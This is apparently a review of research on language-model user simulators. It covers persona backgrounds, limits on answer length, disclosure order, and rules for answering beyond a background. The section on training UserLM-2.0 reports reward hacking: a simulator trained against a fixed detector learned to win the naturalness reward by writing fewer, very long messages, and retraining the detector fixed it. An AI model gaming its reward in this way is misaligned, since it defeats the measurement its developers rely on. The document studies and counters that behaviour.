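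The models reproduced the size of the effects poorly with all four backgrounds. The best combination of model and background reached 0.265 on a second score, where a perfect human replication would reach about 0.93. The models' responses did not reliably distinguish effects that are large in people from those that are small.

The life stories in this test were thin. Gemini Flash wrote each one from a name, age, gender, education and occupation. In the printed example, Christopher Hernandez is a landscape architect who tends his vegetables, plays golf with his brother on Sundays and helps the neighbours with repairs. Nothing in the story bears on how he would split ten dollars with a stranger. The printed template also leaves out the list of demographics when it adds the story, and the example never gives Christopher's age or education. The comparison therefore shows that pleasant details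 invented from demographic labels don't help, but it doesn't test what real knowledge of a person would add.

### Stories from models that are not assistants

*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, starts without labels and uses base models, which are language models not yet trained as assistants. When a base model continues the question "Tell me about yourself", it can write as any of the many kinds of people whose text it learned from. One narrator, now in their sixties, remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk and a mother who spent the child's allowance on red roses at 29 cents a stem, while Christopher Hernandez's biography has no comparable details.

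Since nobody has specified who such a narrator is, the method has to find out. It gives the story back to a model, asks demographic questions several times over, and records how often each answer comes up. It then looks for a narrator who resembles each real survey respondent. The weight of a match between respondent *i* and narrator *j* is the product

*w*ᵢⱼ = ∏ₗ P(*d*ⱼₗ = *t*ᵢₗ),

where *t*ᵢₗ is the respondent's actual value for trait *l* (an age group, for example) and *d*ⱼₗ is the narrator's uncertain one. In the simpler of two versions, each respondent gets the narrator with the highest weight. The program then appends the respondent's demographics to the story.

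Kang compared these stories with other backgrounds on three Pew surveys, again using Wasserstein distance. The table gives the distances for the base model Llama-3-70B (lower is better).

| Background | Food and biomedical issues | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography assembled from labels | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Labels as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
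| Story written to fit the labels | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| Free story, matched afterwards | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Half the real respondents against the other half | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Free stories came closest to real people in all three surveys, though they closed only a small part of the gap. Stories written to fit the labels did worse than the short biography in two of the three surveys. With a second model, Mixtral-8x22B, the short biography beat the free stories on politics and on AI, so the advantage of free stories is less consistent than the thesis suggests.

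A story also has to fit the person. On the first survey, when Kang attached the respondents' demographics to randomly chosen stories, the distance rose to 0.270, worse than with the labels alone.

Later stories are longer, and the base model writes them by answering a series of questions about the life of the person it is playing. A chat model rejects any answer that contradicts an earlier one or contains stray text such as web code. Kang tested these stories on questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other. Real Democrats and Republicans differed by an average of 1.63 points in their ratings of Democrats. With a list of labels, Mistral-Small, another base model, produced a gap of 0.05 points, compared with 1.02 with the long stories. In a separate test, stories built from ten questions brought the answers closer to real ones than stories built from one. Rejecting inconsistent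 answers reduced the distance from real answers by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones.

These gains may not carry over to the chat models that most designers use. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the chat version of the model in the table, distances on the first survey were between 0.41 and 0.46 regardless of the background. Base models follow instructions poorly, so rules like SparkMe's would have little effect on them. Kang's compromise is to have a base model draft several answers and a chat model choose one without rewriting it.

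### Two hours of a real person

Park and colleagues used interviews with real people instead of invented lives. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on topics ranging from their life story to their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and the comparison is mostly based on the share of those answers that a simulation reproduced. To keep the test fair, the researchers dropped survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

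| Background | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Transcript and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a natural benchmark because people do not always answer consistently. Dividing each score by it gives 87% for the interview and 76% for the labels. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure had been divided in the same way. It did not mean that the simulations got 85% of the answers right.

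The paragraph that the real person wrote about themselves did no better than labels. Simulations based on it agreed with a prediction from demographics 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Simulations based on both the transcript and survey answers agreed with the person more often, by 3.6 points. A true description can evidently fail to displace the stereotype if it is too short or covers the wrong things.

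The transcripts worked because they contained relevant facts. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and enough information to infer the answers to about four more. If someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues also had a model reduce each transcript to bullet points, which removed the person's way of talking, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they instead deleted a random 80% of the transcript, accuracy was still 67.1%. A moderate number of facts was therefore enough to achieve most of the accuracy in predicting survey answers. A summary may lose more in a spoken interview, where the respondent's manner also matters.

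Claude Opus 5.5 is a chat model, so the result also qualifies Kang's case against chat models. It could have succeeded because it is far newer than the chat models Kang tried on the Pew surveys, or because it was given real people's accounts.

### When detail does harm

When a model writes the backgrounds, it also determines which kinds of people they describe. In Kang's larger pool of about 40,000 stories, 32% of the narrators are under 30, compared with 18% of American adults, and 53% have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35%. In the earlier pool, only 29% of the narrators are women. Matching can correct the proportions, but it can't make the few older narrators as varied as older people are. The percentages for narrators are estimates, because they come from asking a model who its narrators are.

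The bias may grow as a model generates more attributes for each persona. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite work by Li and others on election forecasts and opinion surveys, in which simulated populations moved further from real results as the model added attributes. The instructions can also introduce bias. Liu and colleagues asked for personality, hobbies and relationships, ruled out "problem scenarios", and gave the example of a shopkeeper who loves to help people. Participants written to that pattern are unlikely to include many who are spiteful, bored or bad with money.

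True detail can also make a simulation less accurate. Park and colleagues had their participants play games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. The correlation between simulated and actual choices was 0.56 with labels alone and between 0.45 and 0.50 with richer backgrounds, although the drop was not significant for the interview alone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves better than how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

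In conversation, the model may treat its background as a list of things to mention. Kang compared real users with simulated users who each had private preferences for a day out, such as outdoor seating. When asked only how it was doing, a chat model answered and then immediately brought up outdoor seating, in nearly the same words as its notes. Real users and a base model just said they were fine. Chat models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people. A longer list gives a model with this habit more to mention too early.

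A bare background is still no safer for predicting opinions. In Park and colleagues' study, using transcripts and survey answers together roughly halved seven of the eight statistical distortions measured. Answers varied only 70% as much as real ones with labels, and 87% as much with the richer background. Detail seems to help when it is true of the person and relevant to the question. Invented or irrelevant detail mostly gives the model's assumptions another way to influence the answers.

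### A background that can be checked

To score a test, an evaluator has to check the respondent's answers against its background. If the background is only demographic labels, this check is almost meaningless, because nearly every answer goes beyond them. With a life story, the evaluator has to judge what the text implies, such as whether Marta's taking the bus job for the insurance means she dislikes it. A transcript poses the same problem over thousands of words.

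A numbered list of short statements is much easier to check, and Park and colleagues' bullet-point test suggests that it can be nearly as informative. But none of these studies measured how easily an evaluator could trace a respondent's answers, so the case for lists is inferred from how they work.

The list should come first, drawn either from a real person's account or from decisions a human has approved. It should cover what the interviewer is likely to ask. If Marta's ethnicity plays no part in the case, including it gives the model material for a stereotype and adds nothing the evaluator can score.

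A designer who wants the voice of a life story can write one from the fact list and then compare the two. Marta's story mentions a cannery that closed, which is missing from her fact list. The designer should either add the cannery to the list or cut it from the story. Otherwise, the evaluator will mark the respondent down for inventing a detail that was in the prompt.

With a memory bank, the evaluator needs the whole bank and a record of which entries the program retrieved for each question. If Marta denies ever cancelling a check-up, that record shows whether the model failed to use the memory or never received it.

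## Limiting the length of answers

A respondent with a good background can still ruin an interview by reciting it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, compared 4,000 real conversations with 1,000 simulated ones. The customer's text had a median length of 19 words in the real conversations and 111 in the simulated ones. Simulated customers also wrote more messages, a median of six compared with three for real customers. If the word counts cover whole conversations, as seems likely, real customers wrote roughly 6 words per message and simulated ones 18. An instruction to keep each message short would address the length of the messages but not their number.

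### Why chat models write so much

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that the time and effort of typing limit how much real users tell a chatbot. A model doesn't have this limit, and its training probably encourages longer answers. Developers train chat models towards the answers that raters choose, and both human and model raters often choose the fuller of two answers. The extra detail is useful to someone who asks how to bleed a radiator, but the model also tends to give it when playing the person who asks.

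LLM judges can reward length even when they are supposed to score how well a model plays a user. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an LLM judge gave simulated users an average score of 0.851, compared with 0.772 for the reference dialogues. The paper attributes part of the gap to extra follow-ups in the simulated conversations, which the rubric rewards, and part to a wordy, cooperative style that the judge scores as fluent. The scores differed by at most 0.03 on contextual awareness and clarity, the two qualities that depend least on length.

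In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges of naturalness to train simulators, whose messages grew to an average of as many as 400 words. Commercial assistants are trained differently, but the experiment shows how training can turn a rater's mild preference for fuller text into very long answers.

Larger models do not solve the problem. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could write the next message of a particular chatbot user or Reddit commenter. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B were little better at passing for the real person than a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, and their messages tended to be verbose and heavily hedged. On Reddit, GPT-5 still scored well for similarity to what the person had written, probably because a long answer touches on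 more of the same points. An evaluation that measures only overlap in content can therefore give high scores to answers that are too long.

### Kinds of limit

Designers limit answers in several ways. The instructions in this table are invented for Marta, the bus driver with the sore knee.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence or word cap | Answer in at most two sentences. | How many facts go into a sentence |
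| One point per message | Mention one fact at a time. | How many words the fact takes |
| Verbosity level | You are a woman of few words. | How few words that means |
| Habit from past messages | Write as you do in the messages below. | Whether the habit suits this conversation |
| Only what is asked | Don't volunteer anything. | How much a broad question asks for |

Prompts often limit both the length of an answer and how much information it gives, as SparkMe's does with its limits of two sentences and about one fact. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi, 2026) limited its Japanese respondents to three sentences and 100 characters, and told them not to give consecutive answers of the same length. Some respondents also received a verbosity level. The high level described someone who speaks redundantly, brings up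 things nobody asked about and is sometimes indirect. The low level described someone direct and concise who does not bring up things nobody asked about.

Past messages can show a simulator how long a person's messages usually are, without a numerical limit. Wang and colleagues gave their simulator the person's earlier messages and a summary of the person's stable traits, which another model had written from those messages. Ratings of human-likeness stayed about the same when the simulator received only the messages or only the summary, so a good summary may be enough to convey a style. But the training also penalised messages whose length fell outside a range around the real message's length, so the study doesn't show whether a prompted model would match the person's usual length from examples alone.

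### Words, facts and order

A limit can affect the number of words in an answer, the number of facts in it, or the order in which facts come out over the conversation. These can change independently. Marta could say, "Knee's hurt three weeks, no check-up for six years, and I drive a bus." She could also say, "Well, it's this knee of mine, it's been hurting me for three weeks now." Both answers would pass a 14-word cap, but the first reveals three facts from her list and the second only one.

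Suppose the background contains *F* facts, and the respondent has revealed *N*(*t*) different ones by the end of answer *t*. The share revealed so far is

*D*(*t*) = *N*(*t*)/*F*.

With front-loading, *D* is already high after the first answer or two. Dividing the total number of words by *N*(*t*) gives the words per fact, which measures wordiness separately. A word cap can lower *D* by making the model leave facts for later, which is what the designer wants, or it can lower the words per fact by making the model fit the same facts into fewer words. With a limit of one new fact per answer, *D*(*t*) can be at most *t*/*F*.

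Neither limit determines which fact comes first. If the case is meant to test whether a trainee asks about check-ups, Marta can obey a one-fact rule and still spoil the test by mentioning the six years first. Only the instruction to answer what is asked helps prevent this, and it works poorly when the trainee asks a question like "Is there anything I should know?"

*COMPASS* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that plan within a user's constraints, has a program, rather than the model, decide when the simulated user reveals each constraint. At each turn the program makes a random draw, and if it succeeds, the prompt tells the simulated user to reveal another constraint. The probability of success is 0.4 to 0.6 for slow users, 0.6 to 0.8 for medium ones and 0.8 to 1 for fast ones. With probability *p*, revealing *k* constraints one at a time takes *k*/*p* turns on average, so five constraints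 take ten turns at 0.5 and between five and six at 0.9. The pace does not depend on message length. The method suits a customer who keeps remembering new demands better than an interviewee, whose disclosures should depend on the questions.

The order of disclosure matters because giving details early makes the other side's job easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) contrasts a real customer, who asks for help with a return "under Sarah", with a simulated one who opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. Customer-service agents completed 63.6% of their tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Early disclosure explains only part of this gap, since the simulated customers also tolerated the agents' mistakes and never expressed real frustration.

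### Real users and simulators on 2,000 tasks

Gul and colleagues measured words, facts and order together when they released UserLM-2.0, a successor to UserLM-8B, in October 2026. They took 2,000 test tasks from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had a model divide each task into one to seven subgoals. One subgoal could be to ask for other scientists' views on a question about quantum mechanics. Each simulator attempted every task four times, with Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant and at most six user messages. Another model then marked which subgoals each message expressed.

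The simulators fell into two groups. Prompted assistants were ordinary chat models given Naous and colleagues' prompt, with its instruction to split information across turns without overdoing it. Fine-tuned simulators were trained further on users' messages. Both groups were compared with the people who had written the original conversations.

| User | Words per subgoal | Subgoals covered | Passed as natural | Valid conversations |
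|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 34 | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |
| *Prompted assistants* | | | | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77 | 86.1% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83 | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96 | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99 | 79.2% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 127 | 85.1% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 190 | 76.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| *Fine-tuned simulators* | | | | |
| SFTUser-14B | 120 | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
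| UserLM-8B | 204 | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0, imitation only | 54 | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 59 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Prompted assistants used two to six times as many words per subgoal as people. This number also rises when a simulator goes off task, which helps explain why UserLM-8B used 204 words per subgoal. Nearly a third of its messages expressed no subgoal, compared with 7% of real users' messages.

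The prompted assistants also revealed too much at the start, despite being told to split up the information. Real users revealed 56% of the task in their first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed 70% to 77%. With little left to say, the prompted assistants then repeated themselves. Across all six, 42% to 65% of subgoal mentions were repeats, compared with 39% for people. The study did not test the assistants without the instruction to split information, so the instruction may have helped a little, but clearly not enough to match real users.

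The 56% also shows that real users do not reveal one fact at a time. By a rough calculation from the mix of tasks, a user who always put exactly one subgoal in the first message would reveal about 35% of the task on average, since many of the tasks have only one or two. A strict one-fact rule would make a simulated chatbot user reveal less than real users do. It may still suit an interviewee, who has a narrow question to answer and no task to explain.

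The last two columns of the table combine several tests. Three detectors estimated whether a person had written the user's messages. Gul and colleagues trained one on the output of the simulator being tested and another on the output of all the simulators. The third was Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. A conversation passed as natural if any of the three scored it at least 50% human. To count as valid, it also had to cover at least 80% of the subgoals, end with the simulator's stop signal and avoid basic faults such as copying the task description.

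By this standard UserLM-2.0 produced more than three times as many valid conversations as the best simulator released before it. But the test for naturalness is lenient, since fooling one detector is enough. The detector trained specifically against UserLM-2.0 gave the simulator's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being human, compared with 96.4% for real ones. The version trained only by imitation scored 25.3% against its own detector, so by the strictest measure the later training made the simulator easier to recognise. UserLM-2.0's share of valid conversations also falls on harder tasks, from 91% with one subgoal to 13% with seven, although GPT-5.6-Luna produced none with seven.

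### Training against a detector

UserLM-2.0 first learned to imitate the user's side of WildChat conversations. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score for a conversation was

*R* = *Q* × (*C* + *N* + *T*).

Here *C* is the share of subgoals covered, and *N* is 1 if a detector classifies the messages as probably written by a person and 0 otherwise. *T* is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation once the subgoals are covered, −0.2 if it ends it too soon, and 0 if it never ends it. *Q* is 1 if the conversation has none of the basic faults and 0 if it has any, which cancels everything else. The detector is included to discourage the simulator from packing the whole task into its first message, which could earn a perfect score if only coverage counted.

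In an early experiment, the detector stayed fixed during training. Within 75 steps, the simulator was earning the full reward for naturalness by writing fewer, much longer messages. The detector had been trained to tell real users from the original simulator. It had presumably seen few simulated conversations made up of a handful of very long messages, so it did not classify them as fake. Against fresh detectors, the simulator passed as natural in only 11.3% of conversations, compared with 42.0% for a version trained with no reward for naturalness.

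The solution was adversarial training, in which the simulator and the detector improve in response to each other. Every 25 steps, Gul and colleagues retrained the detector on real conversations and on the simulator's output, half of it recent and half from earlier in the training. If the simulator drifted towards long messages, the next detector would be trained to classify them as fake, and the trick would stop working. The older examples prevented the simulator from going back to a trick that the detector could no longer recognise.

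UserLM-2.0 used 54 words per subgoal after imitation alone and 59 after reinforcement learning, while its coverage rose from 76% to 88%. The simulator learned to be brief by imitating real users' messages, and the adversarial reward mostly preserved that brevity. Gul and colleagues also helped preserve it by choosing, from the versions with high enough coverage, the one whose message lengths and numbers of turns best matched those of real users.

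### Shoppers and people in crisis

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, also found that imitation of real people accounts for most of the effect. They trained a simulator on conversations between customers and merchants' service agents on a mobile app. In 500 sessions, annotators compared a real conversation with a simulated one for the same customer profile and tried to identify the human. They then selected the reasons why a conversation had seemed artificial. One was information overload, an unusually large amount of key information in a single message.

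Annotators found information overload in 87.2% of the conversations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and in about 78% of those by two models from the Doubao family, one of them built for role-play. The figure was 2.6% for Chen and colleagues' own model after it had learned to imitate real customers, and further training lowered it to 0.8%. Annotators could no longer tell the final version, TRACER-7B, from real customers, and picked the human correctly in 49.5% of the pairs, about as often as by guessing.

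The annotators' guide told them to look for overload, explaining that people tend to mention one point at a time, while an AI covers the issue, the background and the request all at once. The percentages partly reflect this advice, but it applied to every model, so it can't explain why the rates differ so much between prompted and trained models.

The evidence from VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, is weaker. Its early simulated users wrote long messages, gave profuse thanks, spent a long time on pleasantries and sometimes described their states of mind between asterisks, like stage directions. Belli and colleagues added instructions on style, then published statistics on conversations with ten chatbots. Assuming that the table counts words, the simulated users averaged between 57 and 66 words per message, while the chatbots averaged between 151 and 457.

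Belli and colleagues take the shorter messages as a sign that the model interpreted its instructions correctly, but chatbots write so much that being briefer than one is a low standard. The paper doesn't report message lengths for the early versions or for real people in crisis, so readers can't tell how much the instructions helped or whether 60 words is about right. Oddly, the simulated users' average message length rose only from 59 words to 66, even though Grok 3 wrote three times as much per message as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

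### What a cap costs

A stricter limit on answer length means a respondent needs more answers to convey its background. A respondent who gives one fact per answer needs at least as many answers as there are facts, and conversations usually have a limited number of messages. Gul and colleagues allowed six messages, so a one-fact rule would make it impossible to finish a task with seven subgoals. The assistant or trainee doctor being tested is then wrongly blamed for the missing facts, because the assistant appears to have failed at a requirement it never heard and the trainee appears not to have asked.

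Without a limit on turns, a conversation can run to extra questions, each of which requires another call to the model and gives it more opportunities to drift from the persona. Limiting answer length also doesn't help a simulated user decide when to leave. Jeong and colleagues had a small Llama model play users for up to 15 messages per conversation, then used a detector to find where each conversation should have ended. The detector shortened 98% of the conversations and reduced the average from 15 user messages to six.

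A single cap for everyone also makes respondents too similar. In Nakano and colleagues' interviews about travel, respondents without a verbosity level averaged 28.5 words per answer, with a standard deviation of 7.0. When half the respondents received the high level and half the low one, the standard deviation rose to 18.2. The talkative half averaged 50.7 words and the terse half 21.3, both under the same cap of three sentences and 100 characters. Interviews about sweets gave almost the same result. At roughly two characters per Japanese word, the talkative respondents were close to the cap, and some probably exceeded it.

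The talkative respondents exposed a fault in the interview systems that a test with only brief respondents would have missed. These respondents tended to drift into small talk, and the systems then often failed to collect the information they needed. Verbosity levels do not make an individual respondent's answers more varied, though. Nakano and colleagues noticed that consecutive answers from the same respondent tended to be alike, despite the instruction to vary their length, and suspect that real people are less regular.

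When testing an interviewer, it seems better to give respondents different length limits than to look for one ideal number. Lengths from real conversations would be a good source for these limits. In the customer-service data from *Screen Before You Serve*, the mean length is 25.8 words and the median is 19, because most customers are brief and a few write a lot. Capping every respondent at the mean would eliminate the long answers without changing the shorter ones.

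### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolated the effect of a length cap, which would require running the same respondents with the same interviewer several times and changing only the number in the instruction. Nakano and colleagues kept the cap fixed and changed the description of the speaker, and their description of a terse speaker also told the respondent what not to volunteer. Belli and colleagues changed several instructions together and published no figures from before the changes. The work on UserLM-2.0 and TRACER compared differently trained models. It shows that training on real conversations can shorten messages and slow disclosure, but not how much of that a sentence in a prompt could achieve.

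It is also unclear whether brevity makes respondents more or less faithful to their backgrounds. The nearest evidence is about assistants: the testing company Giskard reported in 2025, from a benchmark called Phare, that instructions to answer concisely made many models less reliable on facts. A plausible reason is that correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. For example, an assistant asked to explain briefly why an invented event happened has little room to say that the event didn't happen.

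That problem should be milder for a respondent, whose facts are in the prompt and are mostly about itself. If a trainee asks Marta how long she has been on painkillers and her background rules them out, "I'm not on any" is as short as a made-up answer. The greater risk is a question her background doesn't cover. If it didn't mention painkillers, a one-sentence limit would do nothing to discourage an invented answer such as "About two weeks."

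Shorter answers leave less room for invention. If an answer contains *n* factual claims and each has a probability *p* of being a fabrication, the expected number of fabrications is *np*. Cutting the claims from five to one reduces this number to a fifth if *p* stays the same. But an interviewer who needs 20 facts will keep asking until they have 20, and the expected total is then 20*p* with or without the cap. Follow-up questions may even raise *p*, because an interviewer who asks for finer detail about each fact sooner needs details that the background doesn't cover. Counting fabrications per answer would make the capped respondent look more truthful in any of these cases, so a fair comparison must also count them per claim and per interview.

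## Rules for answering beyond the background

Even a long background leaves out things an interviewer might ask about. Suppose a trainee doctor asks Marta, the bus driver with the sore knee, "Have you ever injured that knee before?" Her fact list includes three weeks of pain and a check-up six years ago, but doesn't say whether she had any earlier injuries. A real patient would know, but the model has to reply even though no answer exists yet. Published prompts handle this in at least five ways.

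### Five rules and their wording

The simplest rule is for the respondent to admit when it doesn't know the answer. In the benchmark ColBench, an AI agent questions a simulated user about a Python function the user wants, then writes it. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the simulated user's prompt, which supplies the correct code as "hidden information". The user may answer only from this information and must "SAY YOU DON'T KNOW IF THE ANSWER CAN NOT BE FOUND" there. The rule suits the task because hidden tests decide whether the function is right. If the user invented a requirement, such as rounding to two decimals, an agent that followed it could fail those tests.

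In a related prompt from the customer-service benchmark τ³-bench, the role-played customer must treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown. If the scenario gives too little information to continue, the customer writes a marker that ends the conversation as out of scope. The designer can't use that run but learns where the scenario has a gap.

Another rule is to invent nothing and decline naturally. *Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the patients who talk to its team of AI doctors. The patient must not "imagine, extend, or invent any medical history or details", and can respond to questions about missing information with "I'm not sure", "I didn't notice" or "I don't have that issue". Unlike "I'm not sure", "I don't have that issue" is a denial and therefore adds a new fact about the patient. The AI doctors keep asking until every required field of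 the medical record has an entry or the patient has said that the information is unavailable. They could therefore record the same gap in a case as "unknown" or as a negative finding, depending on which phrase the model chooses.

*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates psychiatric consultations based on 1,193 de-identified hospital records and has the model playing the patient look up details before answering. The prompt forbids made-up facts, examinations, diagnoses and treatment history, and refers the model to a list of events, such as poor sleep, without their details. When the doctor asks when something started, how bad it was or why it happened, the model first writes a search command that names the event. A program returns a short first-person memory, and the model answers from that. The memory for poor sleep describes tossing and turning, waking in the middle of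 the night and feeling exhausted the next day.

Yang and colleagues describe these memories as hospital records turned into personal narratives, but the person or model that wrote them may have invented details such as making excuses not to go to the supermarket or the park. If so, the look-up moves some of the invention to before the interview, where a clinician can check it and every doctor gets the same version. With each answer, the model must also include an exact copy of the record entries it used, so an evaluator can trace the answer. But the prompt still requires an answer when no memory fits the question.

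In *Deep Persona*, Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) try to specify the character's whole world in advance, which they call a "closed-world design paradigm". Unlike the closed-world rule, under which the character admits ignorance, this approach has the designer try to fill the gaps before anyone asks. Dror and colleagues assume that any behaviour the prompt doesn't spell out will decay during a long conversation, so an AI agent interviews a domain expert about the character's history, way of speaking, hidden fears, reasons to withdraw and likely changes as the conversation proceeds.

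The prompt arranges the results in three layers. The external layer holds what the character shows openly. The middle layer holds what it reveals only under certain conditions, as in "If asked about your past, deflect unless trust is established". The internal layer holds motives that influence every answer but that the character must never state, such as a need for approval. No expert can foresee every question, but when the model lacks a fact, it can base its answer on the character's motives and habits of deflection.

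Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *ClinDEF*. They prompt the patient model to "improvise an appropriate response based on the question and your assumed condition" if its information doesn't fully match the doctor's request. This is hard to reconcile with the body of their paper, where they describe the patient as strictly constrained by its case profile and conclude that any errors in reasoning must come from the doctor model.

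The ClinDEF patient also receives a description of the disease it is supposed to have, so the symptoms it improvises will tend to be typical of that disease, which probably makes the diagnosis easier. The patient labels each answer as positive or negative, and one measure of a doctor's efficiency is the number of positive findings per turn, so an improvised symptom can count as something the doctor discovered.

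Five clinicians reviewed 200 of these simulated cases. By majority vote, they judged that 99.0% did not give away the diagnosis and 93.5% were clinically coherent and realistic. Neither criterion covered whether the patient's answers came from its profile, so a good improvisation would meet both.

### One question under every rule

The answers below are invented, and each follows its rule. For the look-up, Marta has a stored memory of her knee hurting as she got off the bus. For the world specified in advance, the designer has decided that Marta is afraid of losing her route and plays down the pain, but forgot to consider old injuries.

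| Rule | "Have you ever injured that knee before?" | Realism | Same in every run? | Risk of later contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" | I don't know. | Poor | Yes | Very low |
| Invent nothing, decline naturally | I'm not sure. *Or:* No, never had that. | Fair to good | Only if the model picks the same phrase | Low for the first answer, higher for the denial |
| Look it up | It started hurting when I got down from the bus. | Fair, but misses the question | Mostly, if the search returns the same memory | Low |
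| Specify the world in advance | It's just a knee. Can you give me something so I can drive? | Good the first time | In attitude, though not in wording | Low |
| Improvise | I slipped on some ice two winters ago, but it healed. | Very good | No | High |

"I don't know" would be a normal answer if Marta were asked about her grandmother's blood pressure, but a strange one if she were asked about her own knee. If she gives it several times, a trainee might reasonably start to test her memory. Similarly, deflecting one question shows her character, but if she deflected every unforeseen question, she would seem to be hiding something.

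Improvised answers sound best but make runs hardest to compare. If the model answers "yes" to a question outside its background in a share *q* of runs and "no" in the rest, two trainees who both ask it will get conflicting answers with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 32% if *q* is 0.2. At that rate, if each trainee asks five such questions and the answers are independent, the chance that all five match is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. Tang and colleagues set the model's sampling randomness to zero, but that helps only if both trainees ask the question in nearly the same way.

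Any invented answer can also lead to contradictions later. If Marta says she slipped on ice, the trainee will want to know whether she saw a doctor, and each new answer has to fit the earlier ones. The patient prompt printed in Tang and colleagues' paper has fields for the disease description and the current question but none for the conversation so far. Their program may supply the conversation separately. If it doesn't, the model playing the patient would have no record of what it invented one question earlier.

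A designer could instead make denial the default, so that Marta says "no" to anything her background doesn't mention. ClinDEF does this for medical tests, where the model that writes the reports answers "normal" if a test is unrelated to the disease. A default "no" sounds natural and is the same in every run, but if the case writer forgot to mention swelling, a patient with a badly swollen knee will deny it. Writing down the important negatives beforehand is safer. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) does this by giving each patient 8 to 16 key facts, which can include symptoms the patient does not have.

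### Kinds of addition

Banning all additions to the background makes a respondent wooden, but allowing any addition makes it unreliable. A designer can instead decide which kinds to allow by considering how each would affect a test of the interviewer.

| Kind of addition | Something Marta might say | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation or feeling | It frightens me a bit. I need that leg for the brake. | Usually none |
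| Harmless compatible detail | Dad has the quiz shows on all day. | None, unless the case turns on it |
| New biographical fact | I slipped on some ice two winters ago. | Adds a finding that is missing from the answer key |
| Contradiction | I had a check-up in the spring. | Hides a fact that is in the answer key |
| Knowledge she should lack | It could be the meniscus. | Does part of the trainee's work |

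The quiz shows are strictly speaking a fabrication, which is harmless in a case about a knee but might be taken as evidence in a case about how well she copes with caring for her father.

An evaluator can catch a contradiction by comparing the answer with the background. A new biographical fact is harder to judge because the background doesn't mention it. The evaluator has to decide whether the fact is implied, harmless or misleading, often without knowing how the interviewer will interpret it.

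The prompt itself may contain knowledge that the character should lack. ClinDEF's patient has the description of its disease, and ColBench's user has the finished code. Telling them to use only the supplied information does not stop them from revealing too much, so their prompts need a separate rule. ClinDEF's patient must use everyday language and avoid copying the description. In *Beyond the Individual*, the patient must not offer medical explanations or suggest a diagnosis.

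The interviewer can also add details that are not in the background. Dror and colleagues propose a "Hallucination Trap" test, in which an evaluator mentions a shared experience that never happened, such as having a beer at the pub yesterday. The character passes if it denies the experience and fails if it agrees or says it is an AI.

The method's two test characters were Sarah, a 17-year-old at risk of suicide, and Evelyn, a teenager who vapes at school. In the reported examples, both stayed in character under pressure. Sarah bristled at a direct question about suicide and coped with a sudden switch from Hebrew to English, while Evelyn answered her parent's sarcasm with sarcasm. None of the examples shows a false memory. The characters' developers held the conversations themselves, and because they knew what they had specified, they may have been less likely than a stranger to ask about anything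 else.

Both characters scored well on a measure of naturalness, which compares a conversation with human ones on repetition, emotional vocabulary and whether each reply picks up newly mentioned things. This measure is little help in detecting invention, because Sarah would have picked up the new topic whether she confirmed the beer or denied it. The study describes a thorough way to specify a character, but it didn't compare its prompt with a shorter one, so it provides no evidence that thoroughness prevents invention.

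### When an opinion implies an event

SparkMe's "reflective, not biographical" rule suits a medical case like Marta's, since her fear about the brake doesn't affect the answer key. Without any feelings, her answers would read like a completed form. Feelings also rarely cause contradictions later, since a person can be frightened in one answer and impatient in the next. Biographical facts can conflict, as they would if Marta said in one answer that she had slipped on the ice and in another that she had never hurt her knee.

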